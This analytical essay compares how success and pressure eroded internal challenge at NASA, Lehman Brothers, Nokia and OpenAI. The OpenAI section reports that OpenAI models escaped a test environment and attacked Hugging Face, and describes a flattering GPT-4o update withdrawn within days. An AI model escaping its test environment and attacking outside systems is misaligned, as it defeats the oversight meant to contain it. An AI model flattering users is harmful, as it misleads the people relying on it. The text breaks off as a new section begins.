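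Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

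If the risk of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The first row of the table uses the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. The second uses Feynman's lower estimate of the risk for rockets whose early design errors engineers have fixed.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
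| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The run of safe flights therefore favours the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100 by only about 1.27 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have become 56% confident in the managers' figure. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights, or 33 years at the 1985 rate, for the record to favour that figure by 20 to 1. A single loss is much stronger evidence, because it is 1,000 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

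Counting safe returns also ignores most of the evidence. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were substantial, flights would show near-failures as well as failures, and the burned rings were near-failures. Officials noted that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the rings to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which an engineer would call a failed design even if the bridge stayed up.

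*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) argues that repeated success leads people to fine-tune a system, trimming it little by little until something breaks. Past successes make them expect more success, even though each adjustment lowers the real chance of it. Suppose engineers relax a rule and the risk per flight doubles from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. The chance that the next ten flights are all safe falls only from 95% to 90%, so the change would almost certainly go unnoticed.

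Feynman found a real example in the blades of a fuel pump in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA would certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the limit at that same time, which left no margin. They justified this by saying that only a complete break counted as a failure. Feynman granted that they might be right that the cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. By 1986, a new blade shape seemed to have stopped the cracking.

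Success can also justify greater confidence. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half, and Feynman credited their engineers with solving many of the problems. The engineers' confidence rested on faults they had found and fixed, whereas managers who trusted the booster joints had mostly raised the amount of damage they would accept.

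### From Challenger to Columbia

GAO's *Space Program Safety* recounts that the commission recommended a new safety office led by an associate administrator. The office was supposed to have its own funding, report to the head of the agency, and have direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority, according to Vaughan. Each centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to check.

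NASA carried out many of the other recommendations and went beyond some of them. It re-examined the parts on its list of critical items, tracked trends in faults, let engineers attend every level of the pre-launch review, and had astronauts sign the final approval. It also hired more safety staff. But after budget cuts, NASA reduced the safety staff again and handed more of the work to contractors, and the improved trend analysis deteriorated.

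The shuttle flew safely 87 times between the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Vaughan says this record revived the belief that the shuttle was an ordinary operational vehicle and made the cuts look reasonable. But it was only slightly better evidence of safety than the 24 safe flights before Challenger. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would still be 42%.

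Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years, although the design did not allow for such debris. Engineers and managers came to accept it much as their predecessors had accepted burned O-rings. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, and Columbia broke apart.

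The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* contradicted NASA's claim, made to investigators in early briefings, that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest hint of trouble. It found that safety staff had failed to assess faults properly and had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. Vaughan adds that they could not run their own tests to challenge an engineer's assessment, and that they depended for funds and authority on the organisation they were checking. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

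The reforms may even have added to the complacency. Before the board published its report, many people at NASA told Vaughan and others that there were no parallels with Challenger. They thought the agency had changed so much since 1986 that it was no longer the same organisation.

### Money, schedules or confidence

Vaughan attributes much of both declines to politics and money. The White House and Congress set NASA ambitious goals without fully funding them, and the agency had to keep launching to justify its budget. In the decade before the Columbia disaster, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. On this view, NASA would probably have cut its safety staff whatever its managers believed.

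A shortage of money explains why NASA had to cut something. It explains less well why safety staff shrank while the number of flights tripled, although launches, unlike inspections, won support in Congress. It hardly explains why NASA stopped requiring Marshall to send its problem reports to Johnson in 1983. Sending them must have cost very little, and the safety director who ended the requirement said it was because the shuttle was operational.

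But NASA called the shuttle "operational" partly because of politics and money. The Columbia board traced the trouble back to compromises that NASA had made to get the shuttle approved. Four test flights could not have shown that the vehicle was ready for routine use, since even with a 1 in 25 risk per flight, there was an 85% chance that all four would be safe. NASA had planned for an operational shuttle and declared one on schedule, so the label is weak evidence that success had changed anyone's mind.

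Older successes may have mattered more. Adam Higginbotham, who wrote a history of the Challenger disaster, reports that success had led many at NASA to think of themselves as "almost infallible", according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. The crew safety panel lapsed before the shuttle's first flight, and this confidence could explain why. But NASA also had smaller budgets in the decade after the Moon landings, and a simpler explanation is that the panel's chairman retired.

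Budget and schedule pressure probably led NASA to cut its safety organisation, and safe flights removed the main argument against the cuts. We cannot tell from NASA's history how much either would have done alone, because fear of accidents and funding rose together after the Challenger disaster and both faded in the 1990s. To separate their effects, we would need to study an agency that stayed well funded while it was succeeding, or one that stayed afraid of accidents while its budget fell.

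### An authority without a launch date to meet

The Columbia board wanted a technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have imposed a launch constraint because of a damaged ring and then waived it himself seven times. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have the direct authority that the 1986 commission had recommended. According to Warwick, the board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

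When NASA heard that the board's report would recommend a new safety centre, it began designing one, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, before it knew what the board wanted. The centre addressed the normalisation of deviance directly by re-examining recurring faults that engineers had already judged harmless. But it could not control waivers, and when the board published its report, NASA discovered that the centre was not what the board had recommended. It then began a separate technical authority. Vaughan, who attended meetings at NASA after the report, describes opposition from insiders, who thought the proposed structure put accountability in the wrong place and would be hard to fit into existing operations.

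The board also told NASA's leaders to change the agency's culture, but didn't say how. On 16 December 2003, headquarters invited companies to bid for a three-year programme to do it, with proposals due on 6 January, a deadline it later extended by ten days. The winning company surveyed NASA's employees, 40% of whom replied, and planned to train managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that the plan treated the problem as one of individual behaviour and left schedule pressure and the distribution of power unchanged.

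The shuttle flew 22 more times without another loss before it retired in 2011. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, there was an 80% chance of this happening even if the reforms made no difference. A list of the waivers that the technical authority refused would be much better evidence of whether the authority worked.

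## Lehman Brothers and Nokia: warnings that did not change decisions

NASA was short of money when it cut its safety staff, so it is hard to say how much its run of safe flights contributed to the cuts. Lehman Brothers and Nokia were both rich when they failed to act on warnings. Lehman, an American investment bank, reported record earnings of more than $4 billion for its 2007 financial year and went bankrupt in September 2008. Nokia, a Finnish company, made half the smartphones sold in the world in 2007, and in 2013 Microsoft bought its phone business.

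### Lehman raises its limits

A bankruptcy court appointed Anton Valukas to find out why Lehman had failed. The resulting *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) drew on internal emails and interviews with more than 250 people.

A risk limit is the most a bank is prepared to lose. A stress test estimates what the bank would lose in a particular disaster, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Lehman's most important limit, its "risk appetite", was the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Staff calculated daily how much of that limit the bank was using.

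Until 2006 Lehman mostly bought mortgages and other assets to package and resell, which its staff called the "moving" business. Its executives then decided to expand into "storage", which meant using the bank's own money to hold commercial property, stakes in companies and loans for corporate takeovers. Lehman could not sell these assets quickly without accepting a poor price. It had about $25 billion of capital supporting $700 billion of assets, and by 2008 it was borrowing more than $200 billion a day from lenders who could refuse at any time.

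Valukas traces how the bank loosened its limits to make room for the new business:

- In March 2006 David Goldfarb, an executive responsible for both investing the bank's money and managing its risk, presented a plan for risk appetite to grow by 15% a year.
- At the end of 2006 Lehman raised the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, an increase of 43%. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion.
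- From May to August 2007 Lehman left a $2.3 billion stake in the property company Archstone out of its calculations. Including it would have shown at once that the bank was over its limit.
- By December 2007 two more increases had taken the limit to $4.0 billion.

A 15% increase on $2.3 billion is $2.65 billion, so Antoncic was asking for roughly what Goldfarb had planned nine months earlier. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

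Another limit capped the size of any single takeover loan. Lehman had agreed with credit-rating agencies to adopt it, and told outsiders that it would make exceptions only in "rare circumstances". The examiner told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that managers decided in late 2006 to disregard the limit because it had kept them out of profitable deals. By July 2007 Lehman had made about 30 commitments that broke the cap on potential losses, some by a factor of six. That summer some executives began to worry whether the bank could fund everything it had promised. Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, wrote that banks have such limits because "markets do seize up".

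### A stress test that missed most of the danger

Lehman ran monthly stress tests using 13 or 14 scenarios. When it adopted them in about 2005, it tested only freely traded assets, such as shares and bonds. Leaving out commercial property and private company stakes was reasonable at the time, because they were a small part of the business and had no daily market price, which made it hard to apply a short, sharp market shock to them.

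The bank then changed but the test did not. By one measure, Lehman's less liquid assets grew from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008. For much of that time the tests also left out takeover loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out, apparently by accident. A draft internal audit in February 2007 advised covering the portfolio's main risks, including illiquidity, but Lehman took no significant steps to include the private company stakes until 2008. Two experimental tests that year showed what the regular ones had missed:

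| | Loss on assets already tested | Loss on assets left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | $2.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Second test | $2.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.4 billion |

Lehman's regular monthly method, which excluded some holdings, would have found only about a fifth of the potential loss in a crisis. It would have shown a loss of 8% to 10% of the bank's capital, compared with 38% to 54% in the fuller tests. If Lehman had doubled the excluded holdings, the monthly result would not have changed. An AI lab's dangerous-capability tests could go out of date in a similar way if the lab designed them for a chatbot and then began selling agents that act on their own.

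Valukas found that nobody showed the experimental results to Lehman's senior management. The bank's main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), knew about the exclusions. A board committee received papers mentioning them in January 2008, but none of the directors he asked could remember noticing the mention. Some said the exclusions looked reasonable.

More demanding tests also changed little. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York designed two scenarios for Lehman, called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, and the New York Fed responded by drawing up new assumptions, according to a passage quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). Courthouse News reports that Lehman failed three of the regulators' tests, and quotes Mary Schapiro, SEC chairman at the time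 of the 2010 hearing, conceding that the agency could have pushed its authority further. By 2008, however, Lehman would have struggled to sell its property even if a regulator had ordered it to.

### The chief risk officer

Antoncic and Alex Kirk both wanted to keep the limit on single loans, even though Kirk ran the business that made those loans and stood to gain from dropping the limit. Chief executive Richard Fuld, president Joseph Gregory and head of investment banking Hugh McGee overruled them.

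Press reports from before the bankruptcy, which Valukas cites, said that Lehman removed Antoncic as chief risk officer in 2007 because she opposed its growing holdings of risky investments. Whatever the reason, she had lost the two most important arguments while still in the post, so internal challenge at Lehman had begun to decline months before she left it.

Antoncic also helped to reassure outsiders. According to SEC staff notes from July 2007, one of Lehman's risk managers described risk appetite as a true, hard limit, and Antoncic then gave "virtually the same speech". In practice, senior managers treated the limit as a guideline. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, Vincent DiMassimo, who worked in risk management, wrote in an email that it "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

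Lehman also had some trouble getting bad news to the board. In January 2007 Dimitrios Kritikos, who analysed the bank's mortgage lending, warned that its subsidiary Aurora had spent four months making its riskiest loans ever while competitors pulled back. In March three executives briefed the board on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). One of them had told a colleague that Gregory wanted the briefing to be candid about the risks but not too detailed, with an "optimistic and constructive" tone. The executives did not mention Aurora's lending and described the wider class of loans it belonged to as "not problematic".

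Leaving Aurora out may have been less serious than it looks. Kritikos later told the examiner that the omission was proper because Aurora's loans were not subprime. Lehman also tightened Aurora's lending standards that same month, so someone at the firm had listened to the warning.

### What the examiner excused

Valukas found that Lehman's executives regularly disregarded or overruled the bank's risk controls, but that this did not break the law. American courts apply a "business judgment rule", which protects executives from personal liability for bad outcomes unless their decisions were reckless or irrational. Lehman set its own risk limits, which had no legal force. They were meant to make managers consider whether an investment was worth the risk, and managers could still decide that it was. The directors knew about the large increase in the risk limit for 2007 and told Valukas that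 they had agreed with the growth strategy.

He criticized Lehman's public statements much more harshly. At the end of the first and second quarters of 2008, the bank used an accounting device called Repo 105 to temporarily move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet. He found enough evidence to support legal claims against Fuld and three finance chiefs over misleading accounts.

The Economist (2010) stresses that for several months in 2007 Lehman's directors did not know the bank had exceeded its risk limit. According to the examiner's report, executives withheld the size and duration of some breaches, but they told the board more than once that the bank was taking more risk, and eventually that it had exceeded the limit. The executives had no legal duty to disclose more.

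Meeting the business judgment rule is little evidence that the decisions were good, and the examiner thought they had proved unwise. It is harder to show that listening to Antoncic would have saved the bank, because she also wanted to raise the limit, though by less. None of the large American investment banks that relied on similar borrowing survived 2008 with that model intact, and government officials also underestimated the mortgage crisis. But illiquid assets contributed significantly to Lehman's failure, and the limits she defended would have left it with fewer of them.

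### Bad news on its way up at Nokia

At Lehman, the decision-makers heard the risk officer's objections and rejected them. Nokia's top managers often seem not to have heard the truth at all. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines how the company lost its lead in smartphones between 2005 and 2010. It draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews began in November 2012 and lasted 80 minutes on average. Vuori and Huy interviewed some people several times, including Nokia's chief executive from 2006 to 2010.

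They describe a cycle driven by two kinds of fear:

1. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They knew about Apple's iPhone roughly a year before its launch and made touch screens a priority.
2. They demanded new phones quickly but played down the danger. One knew that Symbian, the software that ran Nokia's smartphones, needed replacing, but was afraid that saying so in public would hurt sales.
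3. Middle managers feared their superiors and colleagues more than they feared Apple. People told stories of the chairman shouting at staff, and of another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it.
4. They promised dates they didn't believe in and hid poor results from tests with users. One described moving points on a chart to make progress look better. A unit that was running late might keep quiet in the hope that another unit would admit to a delay first.
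5. Top managers had little expertise in software and could not see through these reports. They kept ordering new phone models, which took programmers away from the long-term work of rebuilding the software.

One top manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, although people in meetings always said they were a month or two away. Nokia never began improvements that would have taken six months, since they seemed certain to delay a phone that was supposedly almost ready. In 2009 it launched the N97 to beat the iPhone. One top manager called the N97 a "total fiasco", and another said its failure had come as a surprise.

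Nokia had authentic dissenters. One software leader had worked there for more than 15 years, made important inventions and earned millions of euros, so he had little to fear from his bosses and confronted them directly. A colleague said Nokia "completely sidelined" him. Another manager recalled refusing impossible deadlines and losing some responsibilities to people who accepted them. Top managers said they had wanted new staff with a "can-do" attitude, and in choosing them they paid less attention to the experienced people most likely to be honest.

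### Interviews after a failure

People who have lived through a famous failure want it to make sense, and fear is a convenient explanation. Nokia's middle managers can say they were too frightened to be honest, and its top managers can say their staff misled them. Both accounts make the managers look better than the explanation that they simply built bad phones.

To address this problem, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events separately, and pressed for specific incidents instead of general impressions. They also found written evidence from before the outcome was clear. In 2007, a Finnish newspaper ran a headline saying that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions, and a consultant wrote that the company lacked courage. Two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 also mention fear. Some of the interviews are credible because they include embarrassing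 admissions. People said that charts had been doctored, and top managers said that they did not understand software.

The researchers also showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 accepted it. They sent a summary to 331 current or former managers and received 37 written replies, 34 of them favourable. This support is weaker than it seems, because only 11% of the managers replied and people might accept an explanation that excuses them even if it is wrong.

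A more serious problem is that fear alone cannot explain Nokia's decline if people were already afraid to speak up when the company was doing well. The chairman, whose temper staff described as part of the culture he built, had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, when Nokia dominated its industry. In 2007 the company launched the N95, its most profitable phone ever.

Vuori and Huy argue, plausibly, that fear did more damage once competition moved from radio hardware to software. They point out that Apple's Steve Jobs also frightened his staff, but he worked on the iPhone closely enough that they could not easily mislead him. Nokia's executives relied on other people's reports about the software, which was now the most important part of the phone.

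### Fear, software and apps

Nokia's software was also worse than Apple's. Symbian had an old design, and developers inside and outside the company found it difficult to work with. Apple based the iPhone's operating system on the one it had spent years developing for its computers. Apps made the problem worse, because buyers prefer phones with plenty of apps and developers write for phones with plenty of buyers, so a lead tends to grow. Nokia launched a trial version of its app shop in August 2008, only a month after Apple's App Store opened.

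A comparison with other established phone makers helps to test these explanations. The figures, which Vuori and Huy compiled from market data, are shares of all mobile phones sold:

| | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 38% | 29% |
| Samsung | 13% | 18% |
| LG | 7% | 7% |
| Motorola | 14% | 2% |
| Sony Ericsson | 9% | 3% |

Nokia lost about a quarter of its market share, Sony Ericsson lost two-thirds, and Motorola lost most of its share. The move to software explains all three losses without assuming that each company had frightened middle managers. Samsung, which did well, had adopted Google's Android system instead of relying on its own. Nokia chose to keep improving Symbian until 2011, when it agreed to use Microsoft's software.

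In an article republished on Paul Writer, the two researchers reject the three usual explanations for Nokia's fall: inferior technology, complacency and a failure to see the iPhone coming. Their interviews provide strong evidence that Nokia did see the iPhone coming. Inferior technology is much harder to dismiss as a cause, because the interviews are full of complaints about Symbian, and the researchers acknowledge in their 2016 study that fear was not the only cause. Most likely, weak software put Nokia in trouble and softened reports delayed its response. Honest reports in 2008 might have led the company to look for help sooner, though they could not have given it better software overnight.

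### Success at Lehman, threat at Nokia

Lehman fits the idea of success-induced rigidity quite well. It had not reported a quarterly loss since it went public in 1994, and its managers remembered gaining ground in earlier downturns by taking more risk while rivals retreated. Valukas cites their past success as one reason they put profits ahead of risk limits. Lehman's record 2007 earnings came too late to explain decisions made in 2006, and may partly have resulted from them.

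Competition is a strong alternative explanation. Fuld thought rival banks were making more money by investing their own capital. Lehman was also smaller than its main competitors, so it had a lower limit on single loans and had to turn down deals they could accept. A less successful bank might have dropped the limit for the same reasons.

Lehman raised its risk limits during the boom. It raised them again in late 2007, even though it had been over the limit for months.

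Nokia's top managers felt threatened, and they pressured subordinates and discounted unwelcome reports, much as threat rigidity predicts. But the rest of the company did not share their alarm. Old-fashioned smartphones were selling so well that some people asked why Nokia should make touch-screen phones at all. Many middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone, and a consultant remembered Nokia as one of the most arrogant companies his colleagues had dealt with. The researchers reject complacency as an explanation, but their own evidence shows complacency a level or two below the top managers who feared Apple.

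Nokia is weaker evidence that internal challenge declines after success, because it is unclear how much challenge there was to begin with. One manager recalled conversations about falling trust and growing fear since the late 1990s. This hints at a decline during the company's rise, but nobody measured how openly people spoke in earlier years.

An outsider with access to Lehman's files could have found the problem by listing what the stress tests left out and noting the dates when the limit was raised. At Nokia, the same outsider would have read optimistic progress reports, so trying to use a prototype would have been a better check. One software manager said a competent person could tell what was unfinished just by using one.

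Nokia is also a case of internal challenge growing under threat. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, followed the company's change from phone maker to network equipment company between 2007 and 2013. The research drew on 120 interviews, according to Aalto University's summary, *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018). After years of difficulty, when Nokia had very little success left to protect, the board set new rules for discussion with top managers, asked for many options instead of a single plan, and had managers look at data that contradicted their instincts.

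## OpenAI's board, safety teams and release testing

Nokia's board changed how the company's top managers argued with one another. OpenAI's board tried something more drastic in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. OpenAI was already very successful. It had launched ChatGPT a year earlier, and Altman had announced 100 million weekly users less than two weeks before his dismissal. Over the next three years the company closed or split up several safety teams, but it also added committees, staff and safeguards.

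### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit research lab, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors could challenge decisions more forcefully than any devil's advocate or red team, because they could remove the person whose decisions they doubted.

On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter demanding his return and threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The letter had some support among employees who cared about safety. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on the risks of advanced AI, was among the first to sign. At least one signer had second thoughts after learning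 more.

It is unclear whether safety was the issue in Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, since directors who don't trust what they are told can't judge whether a product is safe.

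OpenAI's success helped to defeat the board by giving employees a financial reason to oppose it, rather than by making anyone complacent. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal would have been worth little if the company had fallen apart. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors could ruin the company in response. Later directors had the same power, but they knew that the board that used it had been defeated.

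### Teams that ended with their leaders

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who later voted to remove Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts. The pledge covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it was spread over four years. If the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, the whole pledge would have come to 2% of the total. The team never received what OpenAI had promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete.

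Sutskever left in May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, another co-founder, led the company's alignment research until he left for Anthropic in August.

Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his staff to other departments. He wrote that no leading lab was ready for AGI, and said that limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. He later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

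Altman had announced a third team, Mission Alignment, on 25 September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The Next Web calls this team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its job as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Closing a team of seven with that task is fairly weak evidence of how OpenAI tests its models.

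All three teams ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. If Leike was right, the leaders of at least one team left because OpenAI was already neglecting it. But OpenAI may also have built these teams around particular people and seen no reason to keep the teams without them. RAND lost its independent thinkers in a similar way, without anyone deciding to silence them. OpenAI had meanwhile grown from 770 employees to about 1,700 in less than a year, so anyone with an objection had far more colleagues to persuade.

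### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI replaced the leader of its Preparedness team more than once. It set up the team in late 2023 to measure whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, such as a biological attack. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare uses of AI, describing himself as an intern. A spokesperson then said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

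In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000, and it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He led the team from February 2026 until that summer, when he moved to another job, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its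 own article.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether people in different teams who report to one executive are still a team. OpenAI had described much the same arrangement in April 2025, so the July 2026 changes look more like a return to an earlier setup, after a few months under Scandinaro, than the sudden end of a stable team.

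It would be more useful to know whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. A model that is slightly dangerous in both biology and hacking may be much more dangerous if it can also act alone for days, and specialists who each study one ability could miss that. Jain may be doing this job herself, but she was also running the rest of the company's safety work.

### What OpenAI added

In May 2024, the month it closed its Superalignment team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board. The first members included Altman and several of his staff, who were unlikely to be independent of him. In September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a board member and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its new corporate structure, that the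 committee could halt a release. On paper, this is the largest gain in internal challenge at OpenAI since 2023. There is no public record of the committee using this power, possibly because managers fix problems first or because the committee never objects.

The Safety Advisory Group dates from December 2023. By early 2025 Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and decided which safeguards a model needed, according to Obsolete. OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced outside cybersecurity specialists, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), and in April 2026 it began a fellowship for outside safety researchers. In November 2026 it announced a pilot, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that gives four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, a secure workspace on its premises.

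### Two versions of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two full versions of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | "Deprioritize" |
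| Final decision on a release | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse it | The same |
| When a model is too risky to release | Its risk is above "medium" even with safeguards | It has "High" capability and its safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| If a rival takes more risk | No provision | OpenAI may require weaker safeguards, on conditions |
| Routine reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, executives and board | For each important release, to the advisory group |
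| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |

The first version explained that people need to practise their decisions before a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI also wanted the drills to cover how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". In other words, staff would rehearse making a safe decision while somebody pushed them to make a profitable one, which makes the drills very close to a war game about the company's own judgement.

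OpenAI said in 2025 that it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a terrorist could get past a model's safeguards, but it doesn't test whether executives would delay a launch when the evidence is incomplete and a competitor is releasing a model the next day. OpenAI may still hold drills without disclosing them.

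OpenAI apparently still rehearses for crises. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading labs were holding Pentagon-style war games about a political backlash against their products. A war game about public anger after a disaster is useful to a company, but its scenario begins after the decisions that might have prevented the disaster have been made.

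Neither version lets the advisory group block a release, and executives appoint its members. In 2023 they were supposed to consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version omits this. The change in the monthly reports may matter more. Under the 2023 version, the directors would have received bad news automatically, whereas under the 2025 version their committee can ask for reports, just as Lehman's directors could have asked about stress tests.

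The clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's achieve less. But every lab could reason in the same way, and standards could then fall step by step. OpenAI added the last condition to prevent such a race, but it slows the decline more than it stops it, because each lab could still lower its safeguards to slightly above its rival's.

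Some changes made the framework stricter or clearer. It now sets criteria for which risks to track, requires a written report on safeguards, and gives employees a channel for reporting violations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update. But he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained in dangerous subjects. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would do that kind of training mainly for models whose weights it plans to publish.

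### From months to days

OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, OpenAI stated in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to successive versions for several months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson said that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair, but OpenAI did not offer its own figures.

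METR said that month that it had received early versions of the o3 model three weeks before release. That is more than a few days but much less than several months, so some outsiders almost certainly had less time to test o3 than GPT-4o.

More testers and automated tests can make up for some of the time lost when a testing period is shortened, but only for flaws that appear quickly. Suppose one team of testers takes 60 days on average to find a hidden flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. A team with 120 days has an 86% chance of finding it, and a team with 5 days has an 8% chance. Ten teams working separately for 5 days would have a 57% chance. In 2025, OpenAI gave a related reason for its new approach, saying that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up.

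OpenAI also released some products before publishing any safety results for them. Its web-research tool, Deep Research, came out weeks before the safety report, in which OpenAI called the tool a frontier model. The company published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said the model was not a frontier model.

The flattering update to GPT-4o, released that same month, shows that extra testing time doesn't help when a company discounts its testers' concerns. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated tests and a trial with users looked good, and the company went ahead. It withdrew the update within days, called the release a mistake and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. The testers had time to notice the fault, but OpenAI gave their opinion less weight than favourable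 numbers from users. This is the best evidence from OpenAI that discounting internal critics made a decision worse, although the harm was fairly easy to reverse.

### The training pause of August 2026

Anyone who thinks that OpenAI simply stopped listening has to explain what it did after the attack on Hugging Face:

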